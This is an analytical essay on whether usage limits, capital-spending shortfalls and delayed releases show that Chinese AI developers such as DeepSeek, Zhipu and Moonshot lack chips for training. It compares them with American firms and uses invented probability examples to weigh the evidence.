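Earnings calls are better evidence than most of what people say about Chinese chips, partly because the same executives face the same analysts every quarter, so a false explanation has to fit the next set of figures too. Tencent's auditor also reviews its quarterly accounts, although a review is less thorough than an audit. And some statements were unwelcome to shareholders, who don't want to hear that the next model will be late or that a fast-growing business will slow down.

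But a chip shortage is also one of the more comfortable explanations a manager can give, because it suggests that customers want the product and lets the manager blame a government instead of the company. Shareholders may even benefit from the shortage. The bank Mizuho called Alibaba's problem a delay and said that scarce compute could support cloud prices and profit margins. It raised its price target for the company's US-listed shares from $200 to $205.

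Tencent's weak AI models seemed to result from a chip shortage but mostly had other causes. Zhang reports that at a shareholders' meeting in May 2026, chief executive Pony Ma compared AI to a ship that Tencent thought it had boarded a year earlier, before finding that the ship leaked. Tencent had since overhauled its research team and rebuilt its training system. These changes fit Lau's statements in 2025 that the company had enough chips for training. Tencent's managers didn't blame export controls for Hunyuan's poor performance that year, though outsiders might have.

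Alibaba has a clearer reason to exaggerate, at least about its own chips. It has filed a confidential application to list T-Head in Hong Kong. Investors will pay more for a chip designer whose products can train a leading model, not just serve it, and Alibaba will gain if they believe T-Head can replace Nvidia. The claim that Qwen is training on T-Head chips therefore needs more support than Wu's admission that cloud growth will slow. A technical report on the new model could provide that support by listing which chips Alibaba used, how many, and for which stages of training.

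## Do American AI firms ration access too?

American export controls don't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from buying Nvidia's best chips. Both companies have far more compute than DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot, but they still run short of serving capacity. In November 2023, OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions because usage surged beyond its capacity after its developer conference. The pause lasted about a month, longer than DeepSeek's suspension of top-ups in 2025.

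### Limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI ran short of computing power again in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT and users flooded it with requests for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 27 March that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary limits while the company made the tool more efficient. In the post, reproduced in TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* (2025), he said free users would soon get three images a day. He didn't give a limit for anyone else, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*. Many readers would have taken the same post from Liang Wenfeng about DeepSeek as proof that export controls were working.

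Anthropic's limits have lasted much longer. It already capped how much subscribers could use its Claude models in any five-hour period, and from 28 August 2025 it added two weekly caps, one for all its models together and one for Opus 4, its most powerful model at the time. It estimated that subscribers would get 40 to 80 hours a week with the smaller Sonnet 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025). Someone who ran Sonnet 4 nonstop would reach the cap in roughly two to three days.

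Anthropic told VentureBeat that its programming tool, Claude Code, had seen "unprecedented demand since launch". But in the announcement that Willison (2025) quotes, it also complained about a few subscribers who ran Claude Code around the clock. One had used "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", which is at least 100 times the fee. No company could afford many customers like that, even with plenty of chips, so this reason for the caps has little to do with a chip shortage. Anthropic expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

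By spring 2026 Anthropic was also lowering Claude Code's limits at busy hours, much as Zhipu charged triple on weekday afternoons. On 6 May it ended this practice, doubled the five-hour limits and raised the API limits for its Opus models. The same day, it announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The deal gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month, about 11 times the fleet that the leaked minutes attribute to DeepSeek. The new limits took effect before all the chips were available, so Anthropic must have already had some spare capacity or been willing to run its servers close to capacity for a few weeks.

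Anthropic could pay for this because its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. It was also lucky with the timing, since data centres of that size rarely come onto the market all at once. Musk said Colossus 1 was available to lease because his company had moved its training to a newer site, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

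A week after the SpaceX deal, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% in a promotion that it eventually extended to 31 August (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). On 29 August it announced a permanent 25% increase from 14 September and kept the 50% increase in place until then (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). *The Raise That Is a Cut*, a blog post by the programmer paddo (2026), explains why subscribers disagreed about whether this was good news. If the original limit was 100, the promotion raised it to 150 and the permanent increase set it at 125, which is 25% more than in April but 17% less than in August.

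Anthropic was probably gaining capacity even as it tightened its limits, though someone who started watching in August might have concluded from the tighter limits that it was losing capacity.

### Cloud companies with more demand than they can serve

Microsoft has been short of cloud capacity for over a year. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that "we have been short in Azure", Microsoft's cloud business, and that revenue could have been higher. CIO Dive reported that Hood expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026, the end of the financial year. In July 2026 demand still exceeded supply, and Hood gave no date for an end, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*. By then Microsoft had doubled its overall capacity in two years and added a gigawatt in the latest quarter alone. A gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, although some of the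 new capacity will have gone to ordinary computing.

In late October, Hood repeated, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Herrera adds that Microsoft has struggled to balance its partners' needs against those of its own models. Tencent and Alibaba must strike the same balance with far fewer chips.

Amazon is also short of capacity. In July its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon would not have enough capacity in 2026 even with $220 billion of capex, and that he expected the same in 2027 (Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By October customers had booked Amazon's cloud capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon earnings preview*. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "Customers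 are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, about 6,200 chips a day, Amazon would take a little over three days to install as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly has, though many of Amazon's chips are its own designs and not directly comparable with Nvidia's.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent a record $51.4 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That figure alone is poor evidence of a shortage, because a company might spend that much either to serve customers who are already waiting or to prepare for customers it expects.

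American companies also ration through prices. Microsoft has moved GitHub's AI features to billing by use, and in October 2026 it was planning to make this the default from 1 December for smaller businesses that subscribe to its Copilot assistant. The change will discourage heavy use, even though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented it as a way to earn more from each customer and did not connect it with a lack of capacity, as *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports.

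### How much should a usage limit change our minds?

Companies with plenty of chips also ration access, so rationing is weak evidence that a company is short of chips.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 AI companies are short of chips and the other 300 can buy all they want at ordinary prices. An outsider who knows only this should be 70% confident that any given company is short of chips. Now suppose that in a typical year 90% of the companies short of chips ration access, and so do 60% of the well-supplied ones. That makes 810 companies rationing access, of which 630 are short of chips and 180 are well supplied. If the outsider then sees a company announce a limit, the chance that it is short of chips is 630 out of 810, or 78%, which is only eight points higher than before the announcement.

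A rarer sign can be much stronger evidence of a chip shortage. Suppose 50% of chip-starved companies show it but only 5% of well-supplied ones do. Then 350 of the 700 chip-starved companies and 15 of the 300 well-supplied ones show it, so an outsider who sees the sign should be 96% confident that the company is chip-starved.

| Invented sign | Chip-starved firms that show it | Well-supplied firms that show it | Confidence in scarcity if seen | Confidence if not seen |
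|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| Rarer sign | 50% | 5% | 96% | 55% |

How strongly a sign points to a chip shortage depends on how much more often chip-starved companies show it than well-supplied ones. Chip-starved companies show the first sign 1.5 times as often, and the second ten times as often. Even though nearly every chip-starved company rations access, rationing is weak evidence of a shortage if most other companies do it too.

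With these numbers, an outsider would learn more from a company that did not ration access than from one that did, because only 10% of companies short of chips go a year without rationing. The outsider's confidence that the company is short of chips would fall from 70% to 37%. In practice the drop should be smaller, because a company short of chips can also avoid visible limits by raising prices.

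DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have all rationed access, but their notices aren't three independent signs that Chinese developers in general are short of chips. If they were, they would raise confidence in a general shortage from 70% to 89%. All three companies released popular models, and two of them sold flat-fee plans for programming tools just as demand for those tools was surging around the world. Anthropic ran into the same problem with Claude Code. A surge that strains every company's servers will lead each of them to post a notice, whether or not any of them is short of chips.

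Nobody knows the real rates. The 60% may well be too low, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have all limited use or admitted to unmet demand since the start of 2025. If companies with enough chips ration access as often as companies without, a new limit is not evidence of a chip shortage. Graham Barlow came close to this view in a July 2026 opinion piece for TechRadar, *I tried to test China’s newest ChatGPT rival but couldn’t get in*. Barlow found Kimi too busy to use and blamed an industry-wide shortage of servers and GPUs.

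### What separates scarcity from high demand?

The length of a shortage is weak evidence of scarcity on its own. An ordinary surge in demand should stop causing shortages once new chips arrive, but Microsoft's shortage has lasted longer than Zhipu's six months of restricted sales, and nobody thinks export controls caused it. Duration is more informative alongside growth in capacity. If a company doubles its capacity and still can't meet demand, demand is growing very fast, but if capacity barely grows while customers queue and the company has money to spend, something is probably blocking supply. Chinese developers rarely publish their capacity, so outsiders guess at it from revenue. Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold in a year while it was turning subscribers away, which looks more like Microsoft's situation than like a blocked supply.

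It is more useful to know whether a firm can end its shortage with money than whether it rations access. Anthropic eased its limits by signing a compute contract, and it has kept signing more. Herrera reports that it has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the compute. That is about $6.8 billion a year, nearly as much as DeepSeek raised in its first funding round. Tencent, by contrast, had cash and waiting customers in 2025 but still couldn't get enough chips for its cloud.

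It is harder to tell whether the smaller Chinese companies were short of money or chips. Zhipu ended its restrictions by adding chips and raising prices sharply, so money seems to have helped. DeepSeek imposed new limits on free users a few months after raising $7.4 billion, which suggests that money wasn't enough, though it may not have wanted to spend the new funds on those users.

Companies also differ in what they say is holding them back. In a podcast interview in late 2025, Nadella said that Microsoft's biggest problem was power and finished buildings, and that it could end up with chips in stock that it had nowhere to plug in. A company in that position is short of serving capacity but not of chips. Jassy complained in July that higher prices for memory and other components had added $20 billion to Amazon's capital spending for the year, but Amazon could still get the parts by paying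 more. DeepSeek and Tencent named restrictions on foreign chips or the limited output of Chinese factories, and a buyer can't quickly fix either problem by paying more.

A company can face several bottlenecks at once. If Microsoft solved its power problem, it might still lack enough chips.

American companies also underspend, although unspent money is harder to fake than an explanation because it appears in the accounts. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the quarter to September 2026 and spent $45.2 billion. That was about 10% less than forecast, close to Tencent's estimated shortfall of 12% for 2025.

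Microsoft and Tencent gave different reasons. Hood blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, which could mean unfinished buildings, missing power connections or missing chips. Microsoft's capex still rose by 10% from the previous quarter, and the company expected it to pass $50 billion in the next one. Tencent blamed a lack of AI chips, and its capex fell by a third in a single quarter. So an outsider should look for a company that has the money and the customers, plans to buy chips, and then cuts its spending because it can't get them. This combination is probably close to the rarer sign in the invented example, since a well-supplied company is unlikely to show it.

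Tencent in 2025 is the only case here that clearly fits. DeepSeek comes next, because in its April 2026 statement about V4-Pro it named a supplier and a product it was waiting for, but it published no accounts to show that it had money left over. Zhipu's and Moonshot's limits look much more like Anthropic's.

### Do Chinese companies run out sooner?

American companies ration access too, but the Chinese limits may be stronger evidence of a shortage, because the available figures suggest that Chinese companies run out of capacity at much lower volumes. Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $140 million. That is $280 million a year, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Zhipu's prices are lower, but even if Anthropic charged ten times as much per token, it would have been selling about ten times as many tokens. Moonshot was tightening its customers' quotas when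 its annual recurring revenue had only just passed $100 million.

The same gap appears among the cloud companies. Alibaba's cloud division took in about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $33.2 billion for Azure and $46 billion for Amazon's cloud. All three said they couldn't meet demand.

This is good evidence that the Chinese companies have fewer chips, but it doesn't explain why. An American start-up with Zhipu's budget would also run out of chips long before Anthropic did. The start-up could legally rent more, but it might also have to wait, since larger customers have already booked most of Amazon's capacity for 2027. A fairer test would compare how many chips companies with similar budgets and growth could add in the three months after a surge. Anthropic's 220,000 GPUs is the only such figure that any of these companies has published.

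The claim that Chinese limits last longer has less support. Zhipu restricted new subscriptions for six months and OpenAI for about one, but Moonshot's pause lasted three months at most and DeepSeek's lasted 19 days. Anthropic's weekly caps have been in place since August 2025.

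## Does a shortage of serving capacity mean a shortage of training compute?

Every chip-hour that an AI company pays for goes into a final training run, an experiment, serving, or nothing at all:

total compute = final training runs + experiments + serving + idle time

"Experiments" covers small trial runs, failed runs, unreleased models, and text generated to train later models. Idle time includes repairs and gaps between jobs.

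A usage limit shows only that the serving share is full. The other shares, and so the total, could be almost any size.

### DeepSeek's two disclosures

DeepSeek has published figures for both training and serving. Training V3 took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) splits this into 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training.

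The serving figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, two days after DeepSeek started selling API credit again. In *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek says that V3 and R1 occupied 278 machines at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each machine had eight H800s, so DeepSeek was using 2,224 chips at the peak and 1,814 on average. The average comes to 43,536 chip-hours a day, which at $2 each is $87,072. That matches the daily cost DeepSeek gave, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

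DeepSeek was therefore serving its users with only 9% more chips than it had used to train V3. At that rate, 64 days of serving would use as many chip-hours as training V3 did. Both jobs ran on the same type of chip, so a second cluster the size of the one that trained V3 would have nearly doubled DeepSeek's serving capacity.

DeepSeek did move some machines from serving to research and training at night. Keeping all 278 machines on serving around the clock would have used 53,376 chip-hours a day. Moving them freed 9,840 of those, equal to 410 chips working full time. At that rate, it would take more than nine months to accumulate the chip-hours used to train V3, and a long training run would be disrupted if its chips had to return to serving every morning. The freed time was probably more useful for small experiments.

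None of this shows how many H800s DeepSeek had in total. The company says it served users with "all nodes" when demand was high. If that means every H800 it had, DeepSeek had 2,224 and did no training on them at the daily peak. If it means only the machines set aside for serving, thousands more could have been training all day. The outside estimates from early 2025 differ too widely to settle the question. The serving peak was 74% of the 3,000 H800s that participants in the closed-door discussion thought possible, but about 4% of the 50,000 Hopper chips that Patel guessed.

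We also can't add the size of the serving fleet to that of the training cluster, because V3 had finished training by then and the machines that trained it may well have been the ones serving it.

### Nothing to spare, or protecting training?

Suppose a company has 6,000 chips in research and 4,000 in serving, and demand jumps until it needs 6,000 to serve everyone. If it moves 2,000 chips out of research, customers notice nothing, but research loses a third of its compute. If it leaves the chips where they are, research carries on as before, but customers run into limits. In this example, the public sees a shortage only when training keeps more of the compute.

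A company with 9,500 chips in serving and 500 in research would post the same notice, but it would have few chips left to move from research to serving.

Tencent said it put its own models and products ahead of cloud customers, while Lin Junyang said delivery work took most of the compute at Alibaba.

When a company turns away paying customers to protect training, it values that research at no less than the revenue it gives up. DeepSeek's Ascend chips each earned about $16 an hour in the sample it published in December 2026. If DeepSeek had customers waiting to pay that much and kept a chip of the same kind on research, it would be valuing an hour of research on that chip at $16 or more. Limits on free users imply much less, since serving them brings in no direct revenue.

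On either reading, a long shortage in a profitable service is fair evidence that a company lacks chips overall, or the money for them, but poor evidence that it lacks compute for training. The company may have handled the whole shortage by limiting service to customers, without reducing training.

Customer queues can't show whether training compute is scarce, so evidence about training has to come from statements about building models. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie scored the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Yan also promised a stronger version soon and said M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months, so the low mark helped to advertise both. Still, he was describing a constraint on the model's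 development, not on serving customers.

### Which chips can do both jobs?

A company can shift chips between training and serving only if they can do both. DeepSeek's H800s could, but many chips can do only one, or do one of them badly.

The chips in a large training run combine their results after each batch of text and update a single set of parameters, so they all wait for the slowest chip. When a chip breaks, the run usually stops and restarts from a saved copy. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a run on 2,048 chips will stop about once a day, and a run on 100,000 chips will stop every half hour. These numbers are invented, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) points out that the largest developers train on clusters of that size. In serving, a broken machine loses the requests it was handling, but other machines can take over.

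Training also needs much more memory than serving. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, a copy for serving takes up 1,600 gigabytes, the memory of 20 H100s. To train the model, the chips must also store a correction for every parameter and running averages of past corrections. A common arrangement takes 16 bytes per parameter, which for V4-Pro would fill the memory of 320 H100s, not counting what is needed to process the training text.

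Chinese laboratories have also built their models and training tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) cites one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Huawei's Ascend chips adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. Much of that extra work should be needed only once, because a team can reuse its rewritten tools. Serving is easier to move because it only runs the finished model and doesn't need the software that corrects errors and updates parameters.

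A company can mix different makers' chips if it invests enough. Anthropic's prospectus describes software that divides work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, which the company says took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A Chinese developer with several generations of Nvidia chips and two or three domestic brands faces a similar problem and has less money to spend on it.

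Contracts can also tie chips to one use. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 served customers through its cloud partners, and notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity into research. Similarly, Tencent's cloud runs DeepSeek's models for some customers DeepSeek would otherwise serve itself, but DeepSeek can't train on Tencent's chips.

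Which chips count as training chips can change. ByteDance and other Chinese companies recently found that they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips, according to three people with direct knowledge who spoke to Liu for *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*. These clusters are probably slower and harder to run than purpose-built ones, or companies would have used desktop chips from the start. But a count of training chips that leaves out desktop chips will now be too low.

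### Training on foreign chips, serving on domestic ones

Chinese companies have mostly dealt with these differences by training on foreign chips and serving on domestic ones. 定焦One explains the Chinese shorthand for this, 外训内推, or roughly "train foreign, serve domestic". "Foreign" refers to who designed the chip, and the data centre may be in China or overseas.

In June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that domestic chips were widely used for serving, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. A month later, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that domestic designs made up more than half of the Chinese market.

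A company that works this way has two stocks of chips from different suppliers. Suppose it trains on 5,000 Nvidia chips and serves on 5,000 Ascends. If Huawei delivers another 5,000, serving capacity doubles and the usage limits disappear, but training compute stays the same. If the company then loses access to 2,000 Nvidia chips that it rents overseas, training compute falls by 40% and customers notice nothing. In November 2026, Lau expected that Tencent's next model would take longer to train but that serving would be fine, which fits this pattern.

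A company can also use new Ascends for serving and move its Nvidia chips from serving to training. Once it has moved all of them, more Ascends won't add training compute unless the company can train on them.

A shortage of serving capacity is stronger evidence of a shortage of training compute when the firm could train on the chips it uses for serving. DeepSeek served its users on H800s in 2025, so every chip it added to serving could have trained a model instead. Zhipu said in early 2026 that it was expanding clusters of domestic chips to serve GLM-5. Its queues are therefore evidence about how many chips Chinese factories were producing, and only weak evidence about the chips it trained on.

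The division between chips used for training and chips used for serving is starting to break down. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that a team including Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutes post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June 2026. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters. According to a Shenzhen government post, Feng's source, this required several times as much computing and communication as serving.

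DeepSeek wasn't among the partners Feng lists, so the project shows what Ascend chips can do, but not how DeepSeek trains its models. Post-training can also be a very small part of training. It took 0.2% of the chip-hours for DeepSeek's V3, while pre-training took nearly 96%. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, which would matter far more if that includes pre-training.

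### Reinforcement learning does both jobs at once

Post-training has grown since V3, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving users, except that the answers go to the grading program.

In reinforcement learning, by the rule of thumb, generating a token takes two calculations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. It can still take most of the time, because a model generates tokens one after another and the chips spend much of each step fetching parameters from memory while their arithmetic units sit idle. If generation uses 5% of a chip's peak speed and training uses 30%, generation takes twice as long as training, or two-thirds of the chip-hours.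 These percentages are only illustrative, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also assumes that reinforcement learning uses chips much less fully than pre-training does.

A company could run that two-thirds on chips that are better suited to serving, such as H20s or Ascends, and keep its best-connected chips for learning. It would have to send updated parameters periodically to the chips doing the writing, but this puts less load on the network than pre-training does. Serving machines that are less busy at night could also do some of the writing.

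So domestic serving chips can add to training compute, at least for reinforcement learning. Serving a surge of users also competes with training more directly than it used to, because both use the same chips. A serving shortage in 2026 is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of a compute shortage for reinforcement learning than one in 2024 would have been, but no stronger evidence of one for pre-training.

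DeepSeek's V3.2 has strong reasoning and weaker world knowledge, as we would expect from a company in this position. But DeepSeek may just have found that reinforcement learning was the cheaper way to improve an existing model.

### How do AI companies divide their compute?

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which bases them on company accounts, leaked investor documents and its own estimates of training runs. These figures mostly measure spending rather than chips.

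| Company and period | Research and training | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The OpenAI figure for 2024 is based on documents the company showed investors in September, before the year ended. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, a cost the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it treated the $1 billion as half of the research spending and counted $2 billion in 2024. Assuming three years would make the research share 77%, so the choice makes little difference. The serving figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running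 OpenAI's models in its own products.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that research accounted for roughly half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. OpenAI had projected spending about $9 billion on research compute that year, which is 55% of its reported total cloud bill of $16.3 billion.

The share of OpenAI's computing capacity used for research fell from 74% to 50% in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, so the amount used for research roughly tripled. At a company whose capacity grew by only 40%, the same change in shares would have left slightly less compute for research. Fast growth in users therefore threatens training more at a company that can't get more chips than at one that can, even if both post the same usage limits.

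Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate their share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Zhipu and 22.6% for MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because about 40% of it comes from a guess about one video model, and without that model the share drops to around 12%. Chips sit idle more during experiments than in a final run, so the experiments' share of spending overstates their share of the calculations.

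If DeepSeek resembled the two Chinese companies, the research around V3 took three to seven times as many chip-hours as its final run. A company protecting its "training" compute is mostly protecting experiments. Experiments are also the easiest work to cut when users surge, because a company can postpone small jobs one at a time but can't easily take chips out of a large run halfway through.

### Do these figures apply to Chinese companies in 2026?

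The American shares are a poor guide to Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic serve far more paying customers and, unlike DeepSeek, don't let other companies host their leading models for free. The shares also go out of date quickly. In 2025 Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, its $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have required about $7 billion of serving compute, but Forlini reports that its entire compute bill was $5.6 billion.

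The Chinese figures come from audited listing documents, so they are more reliable than leaks, but they cover only two start-ups before the surge of 2026. Zhipu's research figure also counts only fees for other companies' computing services, not the cost of its own hardware. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba have published nothing comparable, and Lin's remark suggests that Alibaba's Qwen team had a very different split from Zhipu's.

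Final training runs probably use a minority of research compute at other firms too, since this was true of three companies in two countries with very different budgets.

The old figures still help to interpret Zhipu's six months of restricted sales. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent about 20 times as much on research compute as on serving, so it could have doubled its serving budget by cutting its research budget by 5%. A year later, its API and developer business was taking in about $120 million in six months. If Zhipu had spent all of that on serving and kept research spending at its earlier level, research would still have made up about 60% of the combined spending.

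When Zhipu cut daily sales of new subscriptions by 80%, it probably still had more compute in research than in serving. It is therefore more likely that Zhipu was protecting its research than that it had no compute left to move to serving. Zhipu could also have been losing money on its coding plans, because their allowances were so generous, and the chips it rented for research may have been unsuitable or too expensive for serving GLM-5.

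## Have chip shortages delayed new Chinese models?

A delayed model release is better evidence about training compute than a usage limit is, because a release date depends mostly on when the developer finishes training and very little on user demand.

Suppose a company wants to train a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about 7.6 million chip-hours at the efficiency DeepSeek reached with V3. Training would take about two months with 5,000 chips and about four with 2,500. Having fewer chips would also slow the experiments that come before the final run, so the run would probably start later.

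Delays can still be misleading evidence of a chip shortage. Outsiders can't identify a delay without knowing the planned release date, which Chinese developers rarely publish. A company short of chips can also meet its release date by training a smaller model or updating an old one. And a company may delay a finished model because it lacks the chips to serve it to users.

### GLM-5.5 misses its date

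On 26 November 2026, Reuters published the most detailed account of recent delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the version in The Business Times, cites two unnamed people who said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind schedule. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.

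One of the two people blamed part of the delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. The same person said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new American rule on overseas compute could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If that is right, Zhipu was still training GLM-5.5 in late November rather than holding back a finished model.

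The American rule can't explain why Zhipu missed its November release date, because Washington announced the rule only on 16 November, when a model due out that month should have been nearly finished. Only the further delay that the source predicts would come from the rule.

That prediction also makes sense only if Zhipu uses American chips abroad for part of its training. Zhipu's data centre of domestic chips is partly switched on, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Those chips are presumably too few, or not yet good enough, to finish GLM-5.5 on schedule.

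Moonshot had not missed a release date. It usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would put its next model, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. The Business Times attributes the forecast to "people familiar with the matter", a phrase that covers its sources on both companies, so perhaps only one person knew about Moonshot's plans.

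| Claim | Observed or predicted | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Observed, though Zhipu had not published the date | Two |
| Safeguards against distillation held up GLM-5.5 | A source's explanation | One of those two |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Predicted | The same person |
| Safeguards against distillation slowed Moonshot | A source's explanation | One |
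| Moonshot's gap between major models reaches 12 months or more | Predicted, if it loses all overseas compute | "People familiar with the matter" |

### Moonshot's forecast and its record

Moonshot's past releases do fit a six-month rhythm.

| Model | Release | Time since the previous model listed | How Moonshot made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | July 2025 | – | New model, 1 trillion parameters |
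| K2.5 | January 2026 | 6 months | Further training of K2, with images as well as text |
| K3 | July 2026 | 6 months | New model, 2.8 trillion parameters |
| K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 3 months | Post-training of K3 |
| K4 | Around mid-2027 (predicted) | 12 months after K3 | New model, larger than K3 |

But Moonshot started afresh only twice, with K2 and K3, and those releases were a year apart. If K4 comes out in July 2027, the gap between new models will be the same as last time. An outsider who knew nothing of Moonshot's plans would see no delay at all. K4 may also need more time whatever happens to the chips, since Moonshot planned to make it significantly larger than K3, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. (Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's and includes the B200, B300 and GB300.)

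The forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot relies on chips abroad. If compute limits its work throughout, taking 12 months instead of six means doing the work with half the compute. If two of the six months go on tasks that more chips wouldn't speed up, the other four have to stretch to ten, which means losing 60% of the compute. So Moonshot seems to have counted on chips abroad for at least half of K4's training compute, assuming that the sources weren't exaggerating. They may have been, since the forecast gives Moonshot an excuse if K4 is late for some other reason. But a Chinese company has little reason to signal to Washington that the new rule is working.

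Other evidence also suggests that Moonshot trains abroad. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation in July. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The word "likely" suggests that the government was less sure how Moonshot used the chips than where they were.

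Moonshot also seems to have some Blackwell chips in China. Bloomberg obtained documents showing that it rented 32 B300 servers there, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, an eighth of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. Each B300 is more than twice as fast as an H800, but this would still be a small cluster for training a model of K3's size.

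Moonshot has already lost a much larger supply because of the new rule. It dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week that Washington announced the rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times. At that price, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year, or 21 million chip-hours, which is about seven times the rule's threshold. If the chips were as fast as B200s, they could have repeated V3's training about 17 times.

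This is the best evidence so far that the rule has reduced the compute available to a Chinese developer, since Moonshot had the money and a willing supplier but still gave up the chips. It is evidence only of a smaller supply, because the two people may not have known how much of the capacity Moonshot meant to use for training. Moonshot has also been looking for chips in Europe, mostly for serving, though it asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The same rule covers data centres in Europe, so moving there would probably help Moonshot more with serving than with training K4.

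### Did distillation safeguards cause the delays?

Distillation can save a developer a lot of compute. If a model solves a hard problem only once in 50 attempts during reinforcement learning, the developer has to generate 50 answers to get one good example. A stronger model might solve the problem on the first try, and the developer can then train on that answer after a single request.

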